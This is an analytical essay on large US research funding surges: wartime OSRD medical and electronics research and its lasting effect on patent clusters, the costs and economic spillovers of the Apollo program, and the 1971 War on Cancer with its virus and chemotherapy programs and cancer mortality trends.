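The medical committee worked on atabrine while looking for a better drug. Researchers checked whether the American version was pure enough, tried different doses and developed new ways to measure its effect. Others tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Some of the committee's drug trials used prisoners and patients in institutions, in ways that would not be allowed today.

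This kind of search is easy to divide, so OSRD spread the work among many laboratories instead of concentrating it as it had for radar. More than 100 firms and institutions supplied compounds or information. Many of the firms never signed a contract, perhaps because they disliked the patent terms. The committee let them submit some compounds in confidence. Bush wanted more openness, but the program's leader put more weight on protecting the companies.

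The malaria division received $5.5 million, or 22% of the medical committee's contract money, more than any other division. Its wartime benefit came from learning to use an existing drug, atabrine, which researchers had established was safe and effective by 1943. General Douglas MacArthur essentially ordered his troops to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply in 1944. The search for a new drug led to chloroquine, which came too late for the war but transformed treatment soon afterward.

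### Why patenting kept growing after the war

*America, Jump-started* reports that by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters had a 40% to 50% lead in patenting. Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and the resulting patents. They defined a cluster as one field of technology in one county, and measured its exposure to the surge as the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting across clusters in each year from 1930 to 1970.

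Clusters that received more wartime funding had grown at similar rates before the war to those that received less. They diverged afterward, and the gap kept widening. A cluster with twice the exposure to that funding as another had gained about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back to about their prewar level when it ended. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level, so the lasting growth was not simply a continuation of the wartime boom.

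Gross and Sampat tested three explanations for the growth in patenting. One was that people went on developing OSRD's own inventions, but patents that cited OSRD patents accounted for little of the growth, as did the firms that had produced OSRD patents. Another was that federal money kept going to the same places. Much of it did, but controlling for the government-funded share of each cluster's postwar patents left the estimates unchanged, and the effect was similar in clusters with little and with much postwar government research.

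They conclude that the funding set off agglomeration, in which firms gather near others in their field to hire from the same pool of specialists and learn from one another. Consistent with this, local firms moved into the funded technologies, distant firms in those technologies shifted research to the funded counties, and new firms appeared. Patents within a cluster also cited each other more often, and the largest patent holder's share declined.

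This makes a good case against continued research funding as the main cause, but it does not rule out every kind of federal money. The test uses patents from government-funded research, but the Cold War military also bought huge quantities of finished electronics. A company that moved closer to this customer while paying for its own research would look like evidence of agglomeration.

Selection is another concern, because OSRD picked contractors that it expected to deliver quickly. In the American Economic Association interview *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross acknowledges that the places with more expertise were more inventive before the war, but says their lead was not growing. The study compares changes in patenting, so a constant lead does not distort its results. But it can't rule out that electronics around Boston would have grown rapidly after 1945 without the wartime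 laboratories.

All of the long-run effect came from counties that already ranked in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. Clusters that received little wartime funding declined, and Gross and Sampat suspect that some research moved from them to the heavily funded clusters. If so, the 40% to 50% gap between clusters overstates the gain to the country.

The comparison with patenting in Britain and France is a better guide to the national effect. Britain had its own wartime radar program, so the comparison could understate the American effect. It also shows a change in the mix of American invention more clearly than a rise in the total. In the technologies with the least wartime funding, American patenting may even have fallen slightly relative to foreign patenting, so some of the growth in electronics may have come at the expense of other fields.

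Patents are also an imperfect measure of useful invention, since most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The results look similar when patents are weighted by how often they are cited. There is also some evidence from employment. In 1980, employment in electrical and electronic manufacturing was about 90% higher in counties where OSRD had funded related research. That comparison lacks prewar employment figures, so some of these counties may already have been ahead.

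### New and established subjects in medicine

The medical program cost only about $21 million, or $400 million in 2024 dollars. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes its wartime record as mixed. Together with other agencies, the program helped develop new or better vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases that vaccines could prevent by the end of the century. The ratio of disease deaths to injury deaths in the American military fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second. The program deserves only part of the credit, because sulfa drugs were already available and the 1918 influenza pandemic had raised disease deaths in the earlier war.

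The longer-run effects were more uniform. Gross and Sampat sorted the program's 590 contracts by medical subject, along with 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970. They compared subjects with at least one contract to subjects with none, and split the funded subjects by whether they had produced more or fewer papers than the median in the 1930s.

The little-studied subjects had barely been growing before the war but grew rapidly afterward. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), their annual output had risen by nearly 100% since 1930, relative to unfunded subjects, by the early 1950s, and the rise was still about 60% in 1970. Established subjects were already growing before the war. Their relative rise peaked at about 40% in 1946 and had fallen back to roughly its 1940 level by 1970.

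Drug development followed a similar course. In the 1950s, drug categories that the committee had supported produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories, and antibiotics alone did not account for the difference. The list of new drugs begins in 1940, so there is no prewar trend to compare.

Some federal support continued after 1945. The Public Health Service took over about forty open contracts, which became the core of the NIH's program of outside grants. But when Gross and Sampat controlled for whether the postwar NIH funded a subject, the effect on papers remained. They also looked at the medical problems of the First World War, when there was no comparable research program, and found little sign that war by itself had produced lasting growth.

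They attribute the persistence to what the contracts left behind, including compounds, laboratory methods and skilled staff. Pfizer came out of the war able to make antibiotics on a large scale, and went on to build a research staff and develop other drugs. Methods for separating blood into its components let postwar scientists study what each one did. Research on antimalarials, however, surged during the war and then subsided.

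These results suggest that a surge does more lasting good in a young subject than in a mature one, as we would expect if returns diminish more steeply in later phases of a field. They are weaker evidence about where an extra dollar would do the most good, because the estimates are percentages and the young subjects started small. A subject that doubles its output from 10 papers a year gains 10, while one that grows by 10% from 200 gains 20. The main comparison also records only whether a subject had a contract, so it cannot measure the return per dollar. More heavily funded subjects did grow more, but that does not show whether the last dollar spent on them had as much effect as the first.

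The committee also chose its little-studied subjects selectively. Few papers on penicillin existed in 1940, but it had just saved infected mice, and the main obstacle was a shortage of the drug. Funding can do a great deal for a neglected subject in that position. We should expect less from funding neglected subjects in general, since many are neglected because nobody has found a promising approach.

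The two groups are not entirely separate, because some of the return on the young subjects appeared in the established ones. During the 1940s, researchers in the established subjects that the committee funded made 20% to 30% more new pairings of those subjects with other topics each year than before the war. Many of these pairings involved the new drugs, as when doctors tried penicillin against diseases they had been studying for decades.

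## The Apollo program, 1960 to 1973

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, was then two and a half years old, and the United States had fifteen minutes of experience in human spaceflight. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in April 1961, and Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win. He was interested in beating the Soviet Union, and in November 1962 he told his advisers "I'm not that interested in space", according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*.

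### A problem of engineering and management

Engineers could calculate a route to the Moon with Newton's laws, but they lacked the equipment to follow it. The Saturn V rocket would burn liquid hydrogen in its upper stages, and NASA had never worked with that fuel. Nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit or built a craft that could land people on the Moon and take off again.

Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that some scientists feared astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface as if into quicksand. NASA sent 21 robotic missions in seven years to photograph and map the Moon and practice landing on it. They cost about $12 billion in today's money, a small fraction of the cost of the crewed program.

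Because the equipment would carry people, it had to be extremely reliable. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which developed the rockets, told contractors to abandon mass production methods that tolerated some errors and to aim for zero errors. NASA also installed backup systems throughout, so a single failure would do little harm. James Webb, who ran the agency from 1961 to 1968, always said that Apollo was more an exercise in management than anything else, according to *A Meaning for Apollo*.

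### The money and the workforce

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. Between 1960 and 1965, the number of contractor employees working on its projects grew from 30,500 to 376,700, and its own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of this workforce in 1965.

Sources differ on Apollo's peak share of the federal budget, partly because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service gives 2.2%, counting only Apollo's $3.0 billion in 1966. Kantor and Whalley give 4.4%, counting everything NASA did, including its science and weather satellites. The two sources also disagree about NASA's total that year, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $4.5 billion. That would be about 3.3% of federal spending.

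Estimates of Apollo's total cost vary too. The Congressional Research Service reports NASA's figure of $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reconstructs the spending from budget documents and arrives at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The $25.8 billion includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The lunar effort comes to $28 billion with the addition of the robotic missions and Gemini, a series of flights that let astronauts practice techniques such as rendezvous.

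In November 1962 the Bureau of the Budget expected Apollo to cost $16.4 billion through 1967. The final figure covers six more years, so the comparison is loose, but the error was far smaller than the fifteenfold error in the bomb project's estimate. We would expect a smaller error when the science is settled, although Apollo's estimates had already risen several times by 1962.

### How NASA saved time

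NASA mostly hired firms that already had the skills it needed, such as Boeing, IBM and North American Aviation. In 1965 ten contractors received nearly 70% of the contract money. Members of Congress resented that most of the money went to a handful of states, and NASA answered that it chose contractors for their competence.

In 1962 NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous, a plan in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts to the surface and back. Because the lander didn't have to carry the fuel and heat shield for the journey home, the whole expedition was light enough to launch on a single Saturn V.

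Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had strong reservations about this plan. By November he agreed that the plan now offered the best chance of an early landing, though he thought another method might have been better from the start. The Bureau of the Budget's *Memorandum for the President* recommended further study of one alternative, a two-man ship that would fly straight to the moon's surface. Studying a rival design cost far less than building it at full size, which the bomb project had done with its enrichment plants.

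By the autumn of 1963 the schedule was slipping badly. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. His predecessor, Brainerd Holmes, had wanted more money to hold the schedule, but Mueller changed the testing instead. Engineers had planned to test the rocket stages step by step, with dummy upper stages on the early flights. *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) ordered them to fly the complete rocket from the beginning, a method known as all-up testing.

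NASA had planned six uncrewed flights of the Saturn V but made only two. A commentary published with Mueller's order says the order saved at least several months, and *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* says no landing could have taken place as early as 1969 without it. The method was risky. *Building Saturn* recounts that on the second test, in April 1968, the second stage shut down early and the third stage failed. Mueller declared the testing complete anyway, and the next Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon.

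### The price of an earlier landing

Apollo is a rare case with a contemporary estimate of what extra money would have bought. In an October 1962 letter (NASA, 1962), Webb told Kennedy what it would cost to bring the target date forward from late 1967. The Bureau of the Budget then set out four schedules. The totals here are sums of the Bureau's yearly figures, in billions of dollars.

| Target for first landing | 1963 | 1964 | Total, 1963–1967 |
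|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| Late 1967 (NASA's plan) | 2.7 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Late 1966 ("crash" program) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 16.9 |

Moving the target from late to mid-1967 would have required about $400 million more in 1963 but nothing more over the five years, because later budgets would have been smaller. The next six months would have cost $1.8 billion, or $300 million a month. Much of that would have paid for overtime, extra shifts and work on alternative components in case the preferred ones failed. These are adjustment costs, and they rose steeply once NASA had used up the cheap ways to save time. (The saving from aiming for late 1968 is smaller than it looks, since that schedule would have needed more money after 1967.)

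Even at these prices, the crash program would only improve the chance of an earlier landing. Webb put the odds of meeting target dates so far ahead at no better than fifty-fifty, though he called the odds of landing within the decade excellent. Neither NASA nor the Bureau of the Budget thought the program was worth its cost.

Webb also feared that concentrating on Apollo would leave projects it depended on underfunded. One was Centaur, an upper-stage rocket meant for robotic probes. It gave NASA experience with liquid hydrogen, which later helped the engineers who built the Saturn V. A surge with a narrow goal can easily neglect such work, because the work's usefulness is hard to see from the program's own budget.

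In retrospect, NASA doubts that more money would have brought the landing forward. No lunar module capable of landing was ready until the summer of 1969, and the delay came from technical problems rather than a shortage of staff. If NASA is right, extra spending would have had a marginal return close to zero on the landing date, the one thing that mattered to Kennedy, even though the program succeeded.

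Apollo may have needed most of the money it received. Its spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the Planetary Society argues that this early money let engineers solve the hard problems in time. Most later NASA programs lacked such early funding and missed their original schedules.

*The Program Management Concept* concludes that the combination of speed and reliability made Apollo much more expensive than the leisurely lunar program that planners had imagined in the late 1950s. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee and delayed the program by more than a year. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. Haste may have kept engineers from correcting these faults, but it is hard to say how much the deadline was to blame, since the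 design would have been dangerous at any pace.

It is also hard to say how much sooner the surge as a whole brought a Moon landing. NASA was already studying lunar flights before Kennedy's speech, so it could plausibly have run a slower program without the surge. The Soviet Union provides no date for comparison because it never landed a crew, and in late 1962 it had not yet committed to a landing. Apollo remains the only program that has put people on the Moon, so the surge could have brought the landing forward by a few years or by more than half a century.

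### Did Apollo make the economy more productive?

Kantor and Whalley's 2025 study is the most careful attempt to measure Apollo's economic spillovers. They wanted to isolate windfall spending, meaning money that reached an industry because the space race needed its existing skills, regardless of whether the industry was about to grow anyway. To do this, they used CIA documents estimating Soviet space technology. They scored each industry in each county by how closely its pre-1958 patents matched the scientific terms in those documents, and counted those scoring above the median as space-capable.

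Their design compares growth in four groups:

effect = (growth of capable space industries − growth of other space industries) − (growth of capable non-space industries − growth of other non-space industries)

The space industries are electronics and transportation equipment, which received almost 90% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. Suppose these industries grew by 60% where the score was high and 20% where it was low, while other industries grew by 25% and 15%. The estimated effect is then (60 − 20) − (25 − 15), or 30 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes any general advantage that went with a high score.

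Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that industries that received the funding expanded by about 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital. But they did not become measurably more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. The data run to 1992, long enough for slow benefits to appear, but the effects in the late 1980s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s.

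The local multiplier, the extra local output from each dollar of spending, was about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. In the 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated a multiplier of 1.6 and described the economic effects as "meaningful", which they changed to "only modest" for publication. Such a large revision is a reason to treat any single multiplier with caution. The productivity finding is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

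Kantor attributes the result to the kind of work Apollo paid for, which he thinks combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. The result is in some tension with Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens's estimate that federal nondefense R&D, which includes NASA, earns society a return of 140% to 210% (summarized by ITIF, a Washington think tank, 2025). The findings could both be right, because nondefense R&D also includes a great deal of basic research, whereas Kantor and Whalley studied only manufacturing contractors.

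It is reasonable to credit Apollo with advances in electronics. Its guidance computer was among the first built from integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. A customer willing to pay high prices for reliable chips gives manufacturers a chance to learn to make them cheaply. Kantor and Whalley themselves list integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation in their draft among the fields that the space race advanced.

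Their method could also miss much of this benefit because it compares counties and because it measures productivity from revenue. If a chipmaker improves its product and cuts the price, its customers gain, but its own measured productivity may hardly change.

The air force was buying integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile during the Apollo years, so the young industry would have had a large customer without Apollo. Surveys of space scientists soon after the landings also suggested that NASA's contribution to new technology was mostly incremental. Apollo probably sped up the development of some electronics, but nobody has shown that the gain was large enough to justify the program. Whalley argues that the right question is how much the country valued sending people to the Moon and bringing them home, but economists have no good way to put a dollar figure on that.

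### After the landing

NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s, before Apollo reached its goal, and by the mid-1970s it had fallen by more than half after adjusting for inflation. Its share of the federal budget dropped from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.9% in 1970 and stayed between 0.75% and 1% from 1975 until the end of the century. NASA and its contractors employed over 400,000 people in 1965 and about 52,000 in 1988.

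Astronauts made the last of six Moon landings in December 1972. NASA's next budget proposal stated that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no funds for 1974. The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and NASA did not send even a robotic mission to the Moon again for nearly two decades. People did not travel there again until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around it on Artemis II (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*). The next landing will come in 2028 at the earliest.

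Some capacity survived the program. NASA built a new center in Houston and greatly expanded its launch site in Florida, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and it still uses both. Patents that NASA owned or funded rose from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969, then stayed between about 150 and 300 a year even as spending fell. But NASA lost the ability to land people on the Moon, because no other customer wanted it once the government had what it asked for. By contrast, the bomb plants kept running after 1945 because the military wanted more bombs, and the wartime research clusters kept growing partly because private firms moved in. A surge aimed at a single event can leave useful facilities and skills behind, but they last only if someone wants them for another purpose.

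Artemis, NASA's current lunar program, has had to rebuild much of what Apollo lost, although it can use commercial space firms and facilities that did not exist in 1961. Dreier projects that Artemis will cost about $105 billion through a landing in 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo through its first landing, both in 2025 dollars. Artemis has received roughly level funding for most of its existence. Even if it lands in 2028, it will have taken eleven years from the presidential directive to the landing, three more than Apollo.

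## The War on Cancer since 1971

Campaigners for cancer research pointed to the Moon landing as a model. In 1969 a citizens' committee petitioned the president with the words "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER." A House resolution soon called for conquering cancer by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. On 23 December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the War on Cancer.

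### The law and the money

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, did more than anyone else to bring about the National Cancer Act of 1971. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), she acted because growth in federal money for medical research had slowed from 1968, and because she suspected the NIH of caring more about biology in general than about curing particular diseases. In 1970 her allies in the Senate set up a panel chaired by the investment banker Benno Schmidt. The panel reported that recent discoveries had opened far more promising lines of research than ever before. It asked for an independent cancer agency, a national plan, and a budget that would rise from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

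Medical scientists fought the independent agency because they feared it would break up the NIH, and Congress compromised. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) stayed inside the NIH, but the president would appoint its director. The NCI's budget request would go straight to the White House, and the NIH could comment on it but not change it. The law also created a three-member President's Cancer Panel, which Schmidt led. It authorized fifteen new cancer centers and a program to spread the best existing methods of diagnosis and treatment.

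Rettig gives NCI's budget for each year, along with its share of all NIH research money.

| Fiscal year | NCI appropriation | Share of NIH research money |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | 19.7% |
| 1972 | $379 million | 25.8% |
| 1973 | $492 million | 28.7% |
| 1974 | $527 million | 30.2% |
| 1975 | $692 million | 33.8% |
| 1976 | $762 million | 34.6% |
| 1977 | $815 million | – |

The budget grew 3.5-fold in six years. Consumer prices rose by about half over the same period, so the real increase was about 2.3-fold.

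Some of this money may have come from other research. The budget of the NIH institute most closely identified with basic biology went from $160 million in 1971 to $187 million in 1976, a cut after inflation. In 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on national television that the cancer program was taking money from basic research. Members of NCI's advisory board partly agreed, according to The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter. The program's supporters answered that nobody could prove the connection. If Kornberg and Luria were right, the net increase in funding was smaller than it appears in the table, and the program's returns have to be weighed against what the other institutes would have found with the money.

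After the surge, NCI's budget stayed at its new, higher level in real terms, whereas Apollo's had collapsed. Congress settled on $1.664 billion for NCI in October 1989, according to The Cancer Letter. That was twice the 1977 figure, but prices had also doubled.

Cancer researchers were much less technically prepared than NASA had been for the Moon landing. Cancer is a group of about a hundred diseases, and in 1971 scientists did not know how a normal cell becomes malignant. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center, points out in the center's *Mission Possible* that NASA already had the physics it needed, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science. Schmidt said much later that his panel had understood this and had wanted the money to support basic research, but the public campaign gave a different impression.

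Rettig faults the scientists who opposed the law for never seriously examining the panel's claim that the field was ready. Knowledge of cancer was better in 1971 than ever before, but he notes that people could have said the same in 1966 or 1976. NCI expected the law to require a national plan and began work on one before the law passed. About 250 scientists in forty panels contributed, and their work filled seven volumes. NCI found the plan useful for explaining itself to Congress but hardly used it to run its programs from day to day.

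### The search for human cancer viruses

NCI's most ambitious attempt to direct research toward a set goal began in 1964, seven years before Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could cause tumors in chickens, but few cancer researchers took an interest until 1953, when others confirmed Ludwik Gross's discovery of a virus that caused leukemia in mice. Researchers soon found more viruses that caused cancer in animals. If viruses also caused many human cancers, vaccines might prevent them.

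In 1964 NCI used a special appropriation of $10 million to start what became the Virus Cancer Program. Carl Baker, who later directed the institute, planned it with two colleagues in three weeks. In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Baker describes their planning system, the "Convergence Technique," which was meant to give the research more central direction. The planners drew the route to a vaccine as a flow chart with phases and decision points, then paid for the steps through contracts. Under a contract the government specifies what it wants, whereas scientists applying for an NIH grant choose their own topic and other scientists judge the proposal. The wartime research office had also relied on contracts, mostly to apply existing science, but the virus program used them to test its own central hypothesis.

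The program's budget had reached $36 million by 1971, so most of its growth came before the National Cancer Act. In 1972 the program spent $42 million, about 11% of NCI's budget. Its record is therefore better evidence about targeted funding than about the surge as a whole.

In the second half of 1971, three teams with NCI contracts each announced finding a probable human cancer virus. Rival scientists in the program argued that one was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells and another was a cat virus. In February 1975, The Cancer Letter ran a headline saying that NCI was convinced it had isolated a human cancer virus. None of these viruses became an accepted cause of human cancer.

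The journalist Nicholas Wade (1971) reported in *Special Virus Cancer Program* that one of the program's contract review panels had nine members, of whom six held contracts from the program themselves, two worked for NCI, and one was independent. Members had to justify votes against a contract in writing, but not votes for it, and abstentions counted with the majority.

In March 1974 a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder reached similar conclusions, which The Cancer Letter summarized in *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. The Virus Cancer Program's $42 million went to 131 contracts, while NCI's ordinary grants for virus research came to $7 million. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. The Zinder committee thought that too little was known about the disease to justify aiming for a vaccine, and that the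 program had become "an end in itself." It wanted all current contracts to end within three years and their holders to compete with outsiders for new ones.

But Zinder's committee thought the total spent on virus research was appropriate, and it considered a viral cause probable for some human cancers. NCI defended its contracts in a reply that the Cancer History Project has republished. The contracts supported about 2,300 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. NCI argued that it could not legally direct research through grants, but it agreed to set up new review committees with more outside scientists.

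People close to the program disagreed about whether it had sped up research. Robert Huebner, one of its leaders, told Wade that discoveries were coming 10 to 20 times faster than they would have without it. Another insider said that grants could have paid for the same work for a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Neither offered a comparison that could resolve the disagreement.

### What the virus program produced instead

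The program never produced its vaccine. In a 1996 interview, Baker said that NCI and the scientists it funded had identified over 200 viruses that caused cancer in animals, but that only two or three were established causes of cancer in people. The hypothesis was partly right. In 1983, researchers identified two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, and NCI scientists later helped develop a vaccine against the virus. But papillomaviruses carry their genes as DNA, and the program had turned mainly to RNA viruses after a survey of cancer patients for one group of DNA viruses was negative.

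Research on the RNA viruses led to a better explanation of cancer. In 1969 Huebner and his colleague George Todaro proposed that animals inherit viral genes in all their cells, including an "oncogene" that can make a cell cancerous. *Kirsten Ras oncogene* explains that they expected radiation, chemicals and aging to switch these genes on. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus closely matched a gene in normal cells. The virus had picked up the gene from a cell. Cancer could therefore begin with damage to a cell's own genes, without any virus. According to *Cancer Genes* (Vogt, 2026), several oncogenes found through such viruses became the basis of successful targeted drugs.

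Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the virus program's own work led directly to the oncogene theory, which replaced the program's founding assumption. Historians had previously described the discovery as a clean break with the program.

The program's other major contribution was supplying research materials. In its early years, laboratories often worked with mislabeled cells or cultures contaminated with stray viruses. NCI paid contractors to produce reliable cells, viruses and antibodies. Companies now sell many of these materials. Even Zinder's committee wanted this service to continue and to be open to scientists outside the program.

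In 1970, David Baltimore wanted to study RNA tumor viruses but had none, as he recalls in Lederman and Greenspan (2021), *An interview with Nobel Laureate David Baltimore, PhD*. Todaro suggested that he ask the NIH program that stored them, and it sent him some. Baltimore discovered that the virus contained reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Most biologists had thought such copying impossible. Howard Temin found the enzyme independently at the same time, so the discovery would probably have come in 1970 anyway. The program may have mattered more to follow-up research, since it gave other laboratories $4.5 million worth of virus to study the enzyme.

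Viruses that use reverse transcriptase are called retroviruses, and HIV is one of them. In the early 1980s, researchers looking for the cause of AIDS detected the enzyme's activity in patients' white blood cells, as *Insights into HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase (RT) Inhibition and Drug Resistance* recounts. They also had methods that cancer researchers had developed in the 1970s for growing and comparing retroviruses. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, said that knowledge of AIDS "really emanated from" earlier work on viruses, genes and cancer.

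Baker presents all this as a vindication, and quotes a 1982 letter in which James Watson called the program's reputation for failure an "unfair public misconception." Baker had helped to run the program and Watson had served on NCI's advisory board, so neither was disinterested. The spillovers are nonetheless well documented, though we can't tell how much later they would have come without the program, since others would have gone on studying retroviruses with scarcer materials. A funder in 1964 could not have foreseen AIDS, and could reasonably have expected at most that better tools for studying viruses would be useful for something.

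### Testing chemicals as cancer drugs

The virus program had borrowed its methods from an older NCI effort to find cancer drugs. In 1955 the government created the Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center, when nobody had proved that drugs could treat cancer effectively. Its scientists gave compounds to mice with tumors and measured whether the tumors shrank or the mice lived longer. Promising compounds went on to safety tests and then to trials in patients. The center also brought companies, laboratories and hospitals together and developed testing methods that later became standard (Mazzoleni, 2023, *The Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center*).

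Vincent DeVita, a former NCI director, has said that every cancer drug available up to 1990 came out of this program. But Wade wrote in 1971 that it had spent $330 million and failed to discover many of the most useful drugs. Both could be true, because a program can test and develop a drug that somebody else discovered.

Chemotherapy helped some patients a great deal. Before it, half of all children with acute leukemia died within four months. By the mid-1970s, median survival at many clinics was three years, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of the disease. But drugs worked best against fast-growing cancers of the blood and lymph system. Most patients had solid tumors, for which surgery was still the main treatment.

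Testing drugs on mice had a practical advantage over looking for human cancer viruses, because scientists could find out fairly quickly whether a compound worked in a mouse and drop it if it didn't. The virus program had no agreed way to tell whether a virus in a human tumor was the cause, a harmless passenger or a contaminant. But a drug could work in mice and then do little for people with common cancers. Both programs had begun years before the 1971 law, and some of the drug program's successes also came before it.

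### The death rate rises, then falls

By 1977 Schmidt's claims had become much more modest. In a report to the president, quoted by Rettig, he wrote that the growth of knowledge "only underlines how vast are the areas of ignorance which remain." NCI officials complained that it was too soon to judge the program by survival figures, since new treatments would take at least 10 to 12 years to affect them.

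In 1986 John Bailar, a former NCI statistician, and Elaine Smith published *Progress Against Cancer?* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the death rate from cancer, adjusted for the aging of the population, had risen between 1950 and 1982. They considered this rate the best single measure of progress and concluded that the country was losing the war. They wanted research to shift from treatment to prevention.

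Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). The age-adjusted death rate from cancer was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, but had fallen 1% since 1991. They attributed the changes mainly to trends in how many people got cancer and to earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing.

The small decline that Bailar and Gornik noticed has continued. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) puts the fall in the cancer death rate between its 1991 peak and 2023 at 34%, which means 4.8 million fewer deaths than if the rate had stayed at its peak. The fall is somewhat smaller when measured from the start of the War on Cancer. Combining these figures with Bailar and Gornik's suggests that the rate is now roughly 29% below its 1970 level.

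Siegel, Kratzer, Wagle and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, attribute the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but do not say how much each contributed. Katrina Goddard and colleagues at NCI estimated the shares in 2024 for five cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. They calculated that these advances together had prevented about 5.9 million deaths between 1975 and 2020. Less smoking accounted for more than half of them, screening for a little under a quarter, and better treatment for about a fifth. Treatment would probably have a larger share if they had included leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, where drugs have done the most good. (Their total exceeds 4.8 million because it covers more years and uses a different baseline.)

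The 1971 surge contributed little to the decline in smoking. Scientists already knew that smoking caused lung cancer, and people quit largely because of health warnings, taxes and restrictions. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution on smoking and lung cancer and sent it to the White House, which had lost or overlooked it by the following March.

The surge in funding deserves more credit for early detection, since NCI paid for projects to demonstrate breast cancer screening. But the Pap test, which detects cervical cancer and the changes that precede it, was already in use before the 1971 law. Some of the gains from treatment came from drugs that predate the law, and others came from drugs that needed decades of further work by companies and scientists in many countries.

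The extra funding could have been a good investment even if it deserves only a small share of the credit for the deaths prevented. From 1972 to 1977, NCI received about $2.3 billion more than it would have if its budget had stayed at the 1971 level. If this money deserves credit for a quarter of the deaths that better treatment prevented in the five cancers Goddard studied, it prevented about 300,000 deaths at a cost of less than $8,000 each in the dollars of the time. If it deserves credit for only 1%, the cost rises to about $190,000 per death prevented. Nobody knows the right percentage, and both figures leave out the later spending needed to turn research into treatments.

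### What a fair verdict depends on

Judgments of the War on Cancer depend heavily on the time horizon. The effort had plainly failed by the campaigners' own deadline of 1976, and it still looked like a failure in 1986. It looks much better after fifty years, but over so long a period it is harder to separate the effect of the surge from other influences. Distant benefits are also worth less to a funder. At 5% interest, a benefit that arrives after forty years is worth about a seventh as much as the same benefit today.

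Incidence, the rate of new cases, is a natural measure of prevention, but it also rises when doctors look harder for tumors. It is still increasing for several common cancers, including breast and prostate cancer.

Progress looks greatest when measured by survival. The share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis, adjusted for other causes of death, has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to 70%. But earlier diagnosis can raise this figure without extending anyone's life. A man who is diagnosed at 67 and dies of his cancer at 70 does not count as a five-year survivor, but he would if screening had found the cancer at 63 and he had still died at 70. Screening also finds tumors that would never have caused harm. If 500 of 1,000 patients survive and screening adds 500 people with harmless tumors, the survival rate rises from 50% to 67%, although just as many people die.

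This objection applies less to the survival rate for cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body. That rate doubled from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. Better treatment probably explains much of the gain, though improved scans may also have moved some healthier patients into this group.

Mortality avoids most of these problems, so Bailar and Smith were right to prefer it for judging overall progress against cancer. It is less suitable for judging a research program because it responds slowly and also depends on smoking and access to care, over which researchers have little control.

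A count of cancer deaths also leaves out HIV research and the other spillovers. These should be included when judging whether the spending was worthwhile, but they are not evidence that the planners knew how to conquer cancer. A fair comparison would also include the spillovers from other research the money might have supported.

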